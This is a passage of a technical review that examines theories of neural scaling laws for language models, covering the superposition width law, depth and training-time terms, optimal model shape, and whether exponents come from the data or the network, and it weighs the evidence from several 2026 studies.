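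The theory also implies a limit on what better data could do. For text with fairly even feature frequencies, the exponent stays near 1 whatever the details. Only data with much more uneven frequencies, perhaps from a narrow technical field, would give a steeper curve. Training methods could instead help by ensuring that a network stores its rare features. Fixing the length of vectors at 1, as the nGPT architecture does, resembles using negative weight decay.

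Developers ordinarily train language models with positive weight decay, which favours weak superposition in the toy model, yet the models' heads are in the strong regime. Liu, Liu and Gore did not study why in detail, but they suggested that features in language are sparse, since predicting a token requires far fewer tokens than the vocabulary contains, and that softmax is good at suppressing small errors.

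### How much the measurements prove

The overlap measurements are the most direct evidence and also the easiest to explain in other ways. For 50,257 vectors in 1,600 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 0.000625 if the directions are random, and the lowest possible value is 0.000605. An untrained, randomly initialized head would therefore pass the test almost as well as one whose vectors are perfectly spread. The measurements do rule out a head whose vectors bunch together in a few directions, because its overlaps would be much larger. They can't show that overlap causes the loss. Liu, Liu and Gore noted that random vectors and evenly spread ones both give 1/m, and which of the two a model has makes little difference to their argument.

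Using tokens as features is a bigger assumption. The toy network has to reproduce the list of features it receives, whereas a language model has to predict the next token, and along the way it uses names, topics and grammatical roles that correspond to no single token. In their talk, Liu, Liu and Gore presented the toy model under the heading "All models are wrong, but some are relevant" and explained that they wanted to isolate the loss caused by representation, setting aside the transformer layers and next-token prediction. That is a reasonable way to study representation loss, but it assumes that this loss is a large part of the total.

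Whether the exponent can rule out weak superposition also depends on which features are relevant. If they are tokens, weak superposition is a poor explanation, because the loss would fall much too slowly. But if they are unknown features in the hidden layers whose frequencies fall as 1/i^1.91, weak superposition would also give a width exponent of 0.91. Excluding this possibility would require measuring those frequencies, which can't be done without knowing the features.

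The Chinchilla inference doesn't favor superposition over other theories that fit the measured exponent for parameters. That exponent is 0.35, and parameters were measured to grow as width to the power 2.52, so multiplying the two gives an exponent of 0.88 for width. The result would be the same if width had no special role and only the total number of parameters mattered. A quantization model with a = 0.35 also gives 0.88, and a model based on an 11-dimensional data surface gives 0.92. The superposition account still has the advantage of predicting a value near 1 without a constant chosen to match the data, which the other two need.

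Some older theories, including the variance-limited scaling that Bahri and colleagues described, also give exactly 1/m, but for different reasons. Liu, Liu and Gore replied that variance-limited scaling is the opposite situation. It has many neurons for each task, and their random errors average out, whereas superposition has too few neurons for the number of features. The distinction is real, but we can't tell from the exponent which situation a language model is in.

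Eigenvalue theories also produce an exponent of 1 if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i². Liu, Liu and Gore replied that those theories assume a power law in the functions the model uses, while the superposition account starts from the data. They asked whether strong superposition might turn many kinds of data into the same pattern of eigenvalues, but did not claim that it does. Fitting a surface in small pieces, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory, did not seem to them to involve strong superposition. They added that superposition could alter the dimension that researchers measure from a network's hidden vectors, which would complicate any comparison between the two accounts.

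In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues concluded that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the head but "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". They also stressed that the 1/m prediction depends on how even the feature frequencies are, as well as on the geometry. They want a test of whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. The toy experiments come close to this, because they vary weight decay to change how features are stored while keeping the data fixed. The language-model evidence, however, comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways at once.

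### Width and depth grew together

Depth is the most important of those differences. In all four families, the larger models generally have more layers as well as wider ones. L_rest has a single value for each family and text collection, so it can't account for a gain from depth that grows with model size, and that gain shows up in the fit as an effect of width. When Liu, Liu and Gore later added a separate term for depth, the width exponent was 0.98.

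A rough calculation shows that width alone can't explain the whole parameter term. Kaplan and colleagues compared two models of nearly equal size, with widths of 1,600 and 4,288. At about 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected Chinchilla constants put the parameter term at 0.31 nats. If the term were inversely proportional to width alone, 0.31 nats for the narrower model would mean 0.12 nats for the wider one. That difference of 0.19 nats is several percent of the total loss, well above the 3% that separated the two models. Having fewer layers must have roughly cancelled any gain the wider model got from reduced overlap.

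Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small transformers in 152 configurations, trading depth against width within each of twelve parameter budgets from 300,000 to 50 million. The best depth increased with the number of parameters N, roughly as N^0.46, which leaves the width to grow as about N^0.27. If overlap in a layer were the only limit, the widest and shallowest model should always have performed best. With ten times the parameters, the best model was about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide. In the Chinchilla series, the same increase made models about 1.6 times as deep and 2.5 times as wide.

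Sun and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the behaviour of the whole network. They combined two measures into one number: how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input, and how much the responses to different changes overlap. Among models of the same size, this number had a positive correlation with the loss of at least 0.95 from 10 million parameters upwards, but hardly any correlation at 1 million and 1.6 million. The result fits the idea that a good shape keeps errors from growing as they pass through the network. But the number mixes the strength of the responses with their overlap and does not count features, so it can't confirm the 1/m account. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger ones had more training data.

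### Katta's argument from shape

The weak effect of shape had already led to a more radical objection. In *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, Katta (2024) argued that two popular beliefs cannot both be true. The first is that superposition within each layer fully explains how networks represent features. The second is that features are universal, meaning that two models that perform equally well on the same data learn the same features.

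Katta considered two transformers with the same number of parameters and therefore, by the scaling laws, about the same loss. Model B is twice as wide as Model A and has a quarter of the layers. If features are universal, both have learned the same total number. The following figures illustrate the argument for 10 million features spread evenly over the layers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
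| Width | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Layers | 48 | 12 |
| Width² × layers | 123 million | 123 million |
| Width × layers | 76,800 | 38,400 |
| Features per layer | 208,000 | 833,000 |
| Features per dimension | 130 | 260 |

Model B has to pack its features twice as densely. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of features per dimension can be at most proportional to 1/(s × ln(1/s)), where s is the fraction of the time that a feature is active. At this limit, doubling the density requires features that are a little more than twice as rare. If s was 0.1% in Model A, it would have to be about 0.045% in Model B. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data, and both models saw the same data. Katta concluded that either the theory of superposition or the universality of features needs revision.

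Katta's underlying objection is that a model's ability to compute grows with its parameters, while its room for representing features grows only with width times depth. Katta had no solution but suggested two directions. A different compression scheme might let the number of features in a layer grow as m² instead of m, or spreading features across several layers might store more of them than the layers could separately.

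The contradiction is weaker than it looks, because the bound is only a maximum. If Model A is well below it, Model B can pack its features twice as densely without exceeding it. The two losses are also only approximately equal, so Model B could have somewhat more interference. Even equal losses wouldn't prove that the two models have the same features. The argument is still a problem for the view that models fill their layers to the limit.

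It also depends on each layer having its own share of the features. But in a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector that later layers can read, so one feature can remain available through many layers. This assumption determines which of the two models has more interference, because squared interference is proportional to k/m, the number of active features divided by the width. If the layers divide the features among themselves, Model B has four times as many active features per layer and twice the width, so its squared interference is double Model A's. If every layer carries the same features, as Liu, Liu and Gore in effect assume, k is the same in both models and Model B's squared interference is half of Model A's. The measured losses barely differ, so on either assumption the number of layers must have a separate effect that roughly cancels the change in interference.

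## 2026: adding depth and training time to the superposition account

A theory with only a width term cannot explain why the number of layers matters. In 2026, Gore's group at MIT extended their account by dividing the reducible loss into three parts. The part that depends on width comes from interference between overlapping features, the part that depends on depth comes from errors in the layers' computations, and the part that depends on training time comes from a bottleneck in training the softmax.

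### Why the loss falls slowly during training

Next-token distributions are often peaked. After "the United States of", for example, one token has nearly all the probability. The softmax gives a token a probability near 1 only if its score is far above all the others, so a model has to learn large scores. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argued that this learning slows as it proceeds, and that the slowdown produces a power law.

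A simplified model isolated the language-model head. A fixed "teacher" matrix turned random vectors of 32 numbers into scores for 128 classes, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. A "student" matrix started at zero and learned to match those probabilities. When the teacher's scores were close together, the loss fell quickly, roughly exponentially. When they were so spread out that one class usually had almost all the probability, the loss followed a power law, even though the data contained no power law.

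The student's matrix soon pointed in the same direction as the teacher's, and from then on it mainly grew. Let β be the standard deviation of the student's scores, and suppose that on some input the correct class leads its closest rival by β × g, where g stays fixed during training. If the other classes don't matter and the teacher is certain of the answer, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−βg)). This is close to zero when g is well above 1/β. Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from close calls, inputs with g below about 1/β, and the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β. So

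excess loss ∝ 1/β

Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is 1/β². If dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², then β³ grows in proportion to τ, and

excess loss ∝ 1/τ^(1/3)

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, which is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. Liu and colleagues used an expansion from statistical physics to derive the same law for any number of classes. The law applies only while the student's scores are large but still much smaller than the teacher's.

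In a numerical check, the loss fell as 1/β^1.15 and its slope as 1/β^2.26, instead of 1/β and 1/β². The two deviations nearly cancel, giving a time exponent of 0.35, close to 1/3. An exponent of 1/3 also appeared when the researchers used data with power-law structure, added layers before the head, or trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits.

The researchers first checked that language models' next-token distributions are peaked enough for the power law to appear. The irreducible loss in the original Chinchilla fit, 1.69 nats, is an upper limit on the average entropy of the next token. For random Gaussian scores to give an entropy that low, their standard deviation must be at least 6.87, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the power law should begin. The researchers then measured the loss of saved checkpoints of the Pythia models and fitted each model's loss with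 a power law in τ plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided once the constants were subtracted. The OLMo models, another public family, gave similar results.

The measured exponent is better established than the explanation for it. In the Pythia models, the spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate and then stopped growing, while the loss continued along the same curve. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in the toy model when they added weight decay. They attribute the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights but have not derived the exponent for that case.

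### Superposition and the speed of learning

Superposition may also affect training, although the one-third law does not involve it. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 1,024 features. Feature i appeared with frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+a), and the correct output for it was its value multiplied by 1/i^b, so common features also counted for more when b was above zero.

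A network with one dimension per feature learned the features in order of frequency, and its loss fell as

1/t^((a+2b)/(1+a))

where t is training time. With b = 0, this is the exponent a/(1+a) that Hutter found for memorization. Chen and colleagues then forced the features into 128 to 512 dimensions along fixed random directions. In the middle of training, the loss now fell approximately as 1/t, whatever the values of a and b. For a = 0.1 and b = 0, the exponent rose from 0.09 to about 1. The paper describes this as a tenfold acceleration, but the factor of ten applies to the exponent and not to the number of steps saved.

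The random directions mix common and rare features, so every update affects all of them. At one point in training, the network without superposition had learned about 400 features and almost nothing about the rest, while the compressed network had partly learned all 1,024. The compressed network had a lower total error at that point, because its many small errors added up to less than the other network's errors on the several hundred features it had barely learned. The advantage was temporary, because interference eventually stopped the compressed network from improving.

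The two networks differed in more than superposition, since only the compressed one had a ReLU and a bias at its output. Both were necessary for the exponent of 1, which nobody has derived. The experiment also used squared error instead of softmax and cross-entropy. Language models improve far more slowly than 1/t. If both processes operate in them, the 1/t part of the loss disappears early and the one-third law dominates the rest of training. Superposition could then help a model start learning rare features sooner without determining the exponent that researchers measure.

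### Why more layers reduce the loss

Extra layers could help by building on one another, with early layers handling grammar, for instance, and later ones handling meaning. They could also move the internal vector along a smooth path, with more layers allowing smaller steps. Or many layers could make rough attempts at the same correction, so that their errors partly cancel. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compared these possibilities with measurements on public language models.

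In a 24-layer Pythia model run on about 2 million tokens of web text, the first and last layers each turned the internal vector by nearly 90°. The layers in between turned it by much smaller, similar angles for 99.6% of tokens, and most of the exceptions were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the vector less, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. If each added layer supplied a new level of abstraction, the existing layers should have kept making changes of the same size. Successive changes also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is hard to reconcile with the vector following a smooth path through the layers.

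Averaging leads to a simple law. Suppose each of ℓ layers supplies 1/ℓ of a correction, and their errors e_1, e_2, … are independent with variance v. The total error is

(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_ℓ)/ℓ

and its variance is v/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the excess loss is proportional to 1/ℓ. Small steps along a smooth path would do much better. Each step would miss the path by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ², and ℓ independent misses would add up to about 1/ℓ^(3/2), for an excess loss proportional to 1/ℓ³.

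Liu and colleagues reproduced both cases with student networks of 6 to 48 layers, trained to imitate a 128-layer teacher. The students had the same width as the teacher, so a shortage of dimensions could not cause loss. When the teacher's layers were all different and random, the exponent for depth was close to 1. When its layers were identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent started near 1 and approached 3 as training continued.

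But an exponent of 1 does not prove that the layers average their errors. The exponent for students of the smooth teacher also stayed near 1 when the targets were strongly peaked, because the students had not finished training. Liu and colleagues rejected this explanation for language models, arguing that their depth law concerns fully trained networks. Yet by their own one-third law, language has peaked targets and training on it is slow. So the unrelated directions of successive changes are better evidence for averaging than the exponent.

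Averaging can occur even if layers do different jobs. In one experiment, researchers gave a model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", corrupted the name of the building, and restored one internal vector at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers mattered, an earlier one that apparently gathered information about the building and a later one that extracted the city. Adding layers could enlarge such groups, with averaging inside each one.

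Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, looked for the origin of the averaging in attention, the operation by which a transformer selects information from earlier tokens. Their small networks had to find the two examples in the context most similar to a new one and average their labels. With a softmax in the attention, the loss above a floor fell approximately as 1/ℓ for every distribution of the data they tried. Without the softmax, it stopped improving after one or two layers. The squared error splits exactly into two terms:

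error = C + (A − C)/ℓ

C is the error that all layers share, which averaging can't remove, and A − C measures how much their errors differ. Both settled at constant values as ℓ grew.

In this design, every layer receives the same unchanged context, and the output is the mean of the layers' predictions. Because averaging is built in, the informative result is that trained layers still made different errors, so additional layers remained useful. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs of a 1/ℓ law when they made the networks more like standard transformers.

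### One formula for time, width and depth

In June 2026, Liu and Gore added the three parts together:

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Liu and Gore hypothesize that the exponents are the same for many architectures and kinds of text, and only the coefficients differ, which they call neural scaling universality. If a model sees each text once and developers choose the batch size and learning rate well, the amount of data D is roughly proportional to τ, so the time term becomes c_D/D^(1/3). On this view, the number of training steps limits the loss more than the supply of text does, so repeating varied, high-quality text should continue to help, although Liu and Gore did not test this.

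The formula determines the best shape for a model. Since N is about 12m²ℓ, the depth for fixed N is N/(12m²), and the two size terms are

c_m/m + 12c_ℓm²/N

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ. At the best shape, the width term is twice the depth term because N grows with the square of the width. The ratio m/ℓ equals c_m/(2c_ℓ) at every size, so width and depth both grow as N^(1/3). The loss from limited size therefore falls as 1/N^(1/3), and the exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.35 in the corrected Chinchilla formula.

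The best split of compute between parameters and data follows in the same way. Since C = 6ND and both terms have an exponent of 1/3, the loss is lowest when the data term equals the size term. Parameters and data then each grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as 1/C^(1/6). Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 64 times as much compute, to train a model with twice the width and twice the depth on eight times the data.

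At the compute-optimal point, the data, width and depth terms are therefore in the ratio 3:2:1. Superposition, the source of the width term, accounts for one third of the reducible loss by its proponents' estimate. All three terms shrink by the same factor as compute grows, so reduced interference also accounts for one third of the improvement. If data are unlimited and only the model grows, its share is two thirds.

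Real models may not have the ideal proportions. Chinchilla has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. With the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla experiments, the model's loss includes 0.097 nats from limited data, 0.047 from limited width and 0.037 from limited depth. Superposition, through the width term, would account for about a quarter of the reducible loss, or 2 to 3% of the total loss.

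### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three families of models. They fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients and constants. As a check, they also repeated fits with free exponents:

| | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 8 models, 13 checkpoints each | 245 training runs | 404 training runs |
| Left out | First one or two checkpoints; two smallest models for width and depth | 10 runs with the least data | 80 runs with the highest loss |
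| Free exponent for time or data | 0.31 to 0.37 (four models) | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Free exponent for width | not reported | 0.87 ± 0.06 | cannot be separated |
| Free exponent for depth | not reported | 0.97 ± 0.20 | cannot be separated |
| Free exponent for parameters | not reported | not reported | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Best width per layer (m/ℓ) | 37 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 | cannot be separated |
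| Best tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

The time law has the most support. The width and depth terms for Pythia rest on only six models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and three constants are fitted to their six final losses. Liu and Gore acknowledge that this evidence is less conclusive. In the Farseer models, width is exactly proportional to depth, so the data can support a combined law for N but not separate estimates of what each dimension contributes. Even the combined exponent, 0.30, is three standard errors below 1/3.

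That leaves Chinchilla as the main evidence for separate width and depth laws, but the fitted exponents depend on which runs the researchers exclude. In their earlier paper on depth, Liu and colleagues excluded the 40 runs with the highest loss and got exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. Excluding the 10 runs with the least data instead changed the width exponent to 0.87 and the data exponent to 0.34, and the change in the data exponent is several times the quoted error. Excluding undertrained models is reasonable, since the formula is meant for large, well-trained ones. But Liu and Gore chose the cutoff that made the fitted constants most certain, which tends to favour runs that already follow the formula.

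The depth coefficient is 2.98 for Chinchilla and 7.26 for Pythia. The hypothesis allows such differences, and the two model families were trained on different text, but a coefficient measured on one family may be a poor guide to designing another.

Shape is a harder test of the formula. Liu and Gore attribute the weak effect of shape to a flat optimum. They estimate that any width-to-depth ratio m/ℓ from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by no more than about 5%. But Kaplan and colleagues compared a 48-layer model with a 6-layer one whose m/ℓ was 715, well outside that range. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the size terms are 0.30 nats for the deeper model and 0.59 for the shallower one. The formula therefore predicts a gap of about a tenth of the total loss, far more than the 3% that Kaplan's group found. Six layers may be too few for the formula to apply.

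### A different best shape in small models

Sun and colleagues tested this more systematically by training 152 small transformers with deliberately varied shapes. If the best m/ℓ were constant, the best depth would grow as N^(1/3), but their fit gives N^0.46. Between 1 million and 50 million parameters, the fitted depth rose from about 5 layers to 32, whereas growth as N^(1/3) would have reached only about 20. At 50 million parameters, the best model they tested had 40 layers and a width of 332, so its m/ℓ was only about 8.

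The result does not depend much on how Sun and colleagues fitted the curve. If the width term falls as 1/m^b and the depth term as 1/ℓ^d, the best depth grows as N^(b/(2d+b)). They also fitted a sum of two such terms with free exponents and obtained b = 0.49 and d = 0.27. Both values are probably too low, because the irreducible loss in that fit went to zero, but together they imply that the best depth grows as N^0.48.

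The two rules lead to nearly the same loss. At 30 million parameters, increasing depth as N^(1/3) from the same starting point gives about 16 layers, and the fitted rule gives about 25. The measured losses were 1.017 nats per byte with 16 layers and 1.016 with 24. The ratio estimated from Chinchilla would give a model of this size about 8 layers, and the 8-layer model had a higher loss of 1.030.

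The models' small size may explain the gap between the exponents, and Sun and colleagues say that their fit does not refute the N^(1/3) calculation. But the corrections that the theory suggests for small models would widen the gap. If the first and last layers do special jobs and only the other ℓ − 2 average their errors, the best depth should grow more slowly than N^(1/3) at first. It should also grow more slowly if the narrowest models are below the critical width that Guo and colleagues found, where extra width helps less than the 1/m law predicts. Interactions between width and depth, which the theory neglects, might have the opposite effect, but nobody has calculated them.

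The training recipe is a more likely cause. Sun and colleagues used the same base learning rate for every shape, without tuning it for depth. They also trained larger models for longer, from about 6,000 steps at 1 million parameters to about 290,000 at 50 million. If deep networks need more steps before their extra layers help, short training would favour shallow networks at the small sizes and make the best depth appear to grow too fast. This is plausible because the measured depth exponent in the toy experiments on depth changed with training length.

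The shapes of large models can't answer the question, because their developers may never have searched for the best ones. A proper test would require training models of many shapes at billions of parameters and tuning the learning rate for each. Until someone does that, the one-third share attributed to superposition depends on a formula whose width and depth terms come mostly from models in which width and depth grew together.

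## 2026: do the exponents come from the data or from the network?

Liu and Gore use the same exponents for every kind of text, whereas the older data theories predict exponents that vary with the text. Reviewers still disagreed. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls it a puzzle that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that exponents are not necessarily properties of the data, because they can also depend on whether a network learns its own features and on how researchers prepare the data.

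In one experimental study, transformers followed power laws even on data that contained no power laws. In another, statistics of the text predicted how fast the loss falls as the dataset grows.

### Random walks on a graph

Barkeshli and colleagues replaced text with random walks on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. A walk starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour, and each node it visits is a token. The next token depends only on the current one, so a network only has to learn each node's list of neighbours.

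Their main graph had 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 edges, with every pair of nodes equally likely to be joined. Nodes had 13 neighbours on average, and few had many more or fewer. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the probabilities of moving between them followed a power law, and the correlation between steps decayed exponentially with the distance between them.

The networks were two-layer transformers of various widths, trained on each 50-step walk once. The researchers tried 14 learning rates with three random seeds each and kept the best result. They fitted E + A/N^α to the losses at each dataset size and E + B/D^β to the losses at each model size. The mean exponents were 1.03 for parameters (α) and 0.75 for data (β).

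Many curves look like power laws over a short range, so the researchers also fitted an exponential decline with the same number of constants. Its squared error was about 7 times the power law's for parameters and 24 times for data. The power law also fit better on every other dataset they tried, by factors from 3 to almost 400. This rules out only one alternative, but some data theories predict an exponential when no power law is present.

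For data, a power law should not be surprising. Suppose a learner simply counts how often each of V outcomes occurs in D samples. Its estimate of a probability π has a variance of π(1 − π)/D, and the excess cross-entropy is about half the sum of these variances, each divided by its π:

excess loss ≈ (V − 1)/(2D)

On a graph, the learner keeps a separate count for each node. Its estimates are worse for nodes that the walk visits less often, but those nodes also have less weight in the average loss, and the two effects cancel. The total excess loss is (2 × edges − nodes)/(2D), or about 49,000/D for this graph, or 0.005 nats after 10 million tokens. Counting therefore gives an exponent of 1 for any graph. The transformers improved more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75.

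The power law for parameters is harder to explain. If a network learned one node's neighbours at a time, as in the quantization model, each node would lower the loss by about the same amount, so the loss would fall in a straight line rather than follow a power law. Sharma and Kaplan's theory does not obviously apply either, since separate tokens do not lie on a smooth surface.

Storage space can't be the limit. Specifying which of the 33.5 million possible pairs of nodes are joined takes about 570,000 bits. The narrowest networks, with a width of 128, had about 1.4 million parameters, enough to store the graph even at 1 bit per parameter. Barkeshli and colleagues suspect that larger networks are easier to train. One pass through a fixed dataset gives a fixed number of training steps, and a larger network gets further in those steps. They add that a perfect training method for each size might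 remove the power law in N. Overlap is another possible explanation, because 8,192 nodes had to share as few as 128 dimensions, but Barkeshli and colleagues did not test it.

The exponents also changed from graph to graph:

| Graph | Power law in the data | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 nodes, 5,000 edges | No | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random, 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | No | 1.03 | 0.75 |
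| With highly connected hubs, 8,000 nodes, 50,000 edges | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Random, 50,000 nodes, 2 million edges | No | 2.44 | 1.36 |

Adding hubs gave the node frequencies a power law but hardly changed the exponent for data. Changing the size of the graph affected it much more. So on these graphs, neither a power law in the data nor the network alone determines the exponents. The results for the largest graph are the least certain, because its power-law fits had the smallest advantage over exponential fits. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the exponents depended on the range of sizes included in the fit, and that the graph results required a careful search for the best training settings.

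### From pairs of tokens back to language

The same researchers then simplified language in steps, starting from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The simplest version kept only how often one token follows another, for about 33 million different pairs. Generating text from these frequencies is again a random walk, on a graph with 50,257 nodes. For intermediate versions, they generated text using transformers with one or two layers, trained on the real pages.

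All the networks in this comparison had two layers and a context of 50 tokens. They used maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates to a network's width.

| Training text | Estimated irreducible loss | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tokens only | 5.40 nats | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
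| Text from a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 3.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

As the text gained structure, extra parameters reduced the loss more slowly. The data therefore affect the exponent for model size, as the older theories claimed. Most of the change happened between the first two rows. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a steady decline all the way to real text, but in these matched runs the exponent did not fall between the last two rows. On real text, it fell from 0.50 to 0.35 only when they changed the training setup, using the standard parameterization, a longer context and larger batches. That drop is about three times the difference between the second and third rows.

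The networks with the standard parameterization were also simple, with two layers, widths of 64 to 2,048 and a context of 100 tokens, but they reproduced the main results for large language models. The exponent for parameters, 0.35, matches the corrected Chinchilla formula, while the exponent for data, 0.51, is higher than Chinchilla's 0.37. When the researchers counted embedding parameters, the best model size and the best amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. Without the embeddings, the best model size grew as C^0.74, close to the 0.73 of Kaplan and colleagues. The familiar laws therefore do not require deep networks or long contexts. Depth and context still affect the level of the loss, since the fitted floor of 2.80 nats includes any loss that only more layers or a longer context could remove.

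### Width without extra depth

These networks all had two layers, so they also allow a test of the superposition account that isn't possible with families such as Pythia and Chinchilla, whose width and depth grew together. In Liu and Gore's formula, a fixed depth adds a constant to the loss, and the remaining gain from model size should follow 1/m.

With the embedding table included, a model of width m has about N = 50,257m + 24m² parameters. N grows about 61-fold as the width grows 32-fold, from 64 to 2,048, so a loss that falls as 1/m should fall roughly as 1/N^0.84. The measured exponent of 0.35 corresponds to about 1/m^0.42, and the loss also fell more slowly than 1/m in the runs with the other parameterization. On the largest random graph, the loss fell much faster than 1/m. Its exponent for N was 2.44, and because N grows at least in proportion to m, its exponent for width was at least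 2.44. Yet the nodes of that graph were about equally common, the case where strong superposition most clearly predicts 1/m.

The available runs at fixed depth do not reproduce the 1/m law. This is a problem for a universal width law but does not refute it. The law applies to large, well-trained networks, while these were small and trained on a single pass through limited data. The narrowest ones may also have been below the critical width at which the law begins.

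The effect of width can also be calculated from token frequencies. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) does this for a model that predicts each token from the previous one, with token frequencies that follow a Zipf distribution. If the embedding dimension grows in proportion to the vocabulary, the excess loss reaches zero when the two are equal, but some remains if the dimension grows more slowly. The calculated curves closely matched measurements on Wikipedia and web text. The model is far simpler than a transformer, but the result shows that a dependence on width is not by itself evidence against the data theories.

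### Predicting the exponent for data from the text

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart calculated the exponent for data without fitting it to a curve of loss against dataset size. Their explanation is that with more text, a model can learn to use tokens from further back.

They first measured how strongly tokens depend on each other at a distance of n positions. For every pair of tokens, they took the frequency with which the two occur n positions apart and subtracted the frequency expected by chance. These differences form a matrix, and its largest singular value measures the strongest dependence at that distance. In text it falls roughly as 1/n^β. (In this derivation, β describes the decay of correlations. It is not the β of the Chinchilla formula.)

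An estimate of these frequencies from D tokens has a random error proportional to 1/√D. A model can detect the dependence only if it is larger than the error, so up to a constant

1/n^β > 1/√D

The greatest usable distance, n*, is therefore proportional to D^(1/(2β)).

The other ingredient is the value of a longer context. Let H_n be the lowest loss that any predictor could reach if it saw only the previous n tokens. As n grows, H_n falls towards a limit H_∞, and the difference is roughly proportional to 1/n^γ. If a model makes nearly full use of the last n* tokens and ignores earlier ones, its loss is close to H_n at n = n*. Putting the two parts together:

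L − H_∞ ∝ 1/(n*)^γ ∝ 1/D^(γ/(2β))

With the values for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, doubling the usable distance takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by 20%. With the values for Wikipedia articles, it takes 3.7 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by 17%.

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its reach. If the loss from using them badly falls as 1/D^δ, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption on TinyStories, using predictions from the previous 1 to 12 tokens. Once there was plenty of data for those distances, the remaining loss fell faster than 1/D^(γ/(2β)) in every case. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models that just count sequences of tokens. If so, the exponent depends on the text alone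 only within a suitable class of networks. Convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learned artificial languages with nested rules from less data than this theory allows.

This also explains why the random walks don't contradict the theory. In a random walk on a graph, only the current node helps to predict the next one, so a longer context doesn't help. All the improvement comes from learning to use the current node better. The theory assumes that the loss from using the available context imperfectly disappears quickly.

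### How well the prediction fits

The researchers trained GPT-2-style networks on datasets of many sizes, tuning the training settings for each. The networks had about 98 million parameters, or up to 600 million for the Wikipedia text. They trained on the same text between 8 and 20 times, so that the amount of text was the main limit on the loss.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|
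| γ (decay of entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (decay of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed exponent, 5 smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed exponent, 8 smallest datasets | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed exponent, 12 smallest datasets | 0.149 to 0.175 | not measured |

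The observed ranges are 95% intervals. The agreement is impressive for a prediction with no adjustable constants, and a more detailed test also supports the theory. The researchers measured the loss separately for predictions from different numbers of previous tokens, n. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) should make the curves for different n merge. The curves did merge for both texts, but less well when the researchers used values of β outside the measured range.

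The inputs are less certain than they look in the table. There are far too many possible contexts to measure H_n by counting, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. The estimate doesn't seem to depend on the type of model, since transformers, a non-transformer called Mamba and a count-based model gave similar curves. But the γ for Wikipedia comes from only three points, and β comes from six points at distances of up to 32 tokens, beyond which the correlations follow a different slope. A network similar to Meta's LLaMA gave another unexplained result on TinyStories. Its curves merged best at a β of about 0.65, which would predict an exponent of 0.25, but its actual exponent was compatible with 0.185.

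With the largest datasets in these experiments, the networks could use only a few tens of previous tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the theory still holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and have contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

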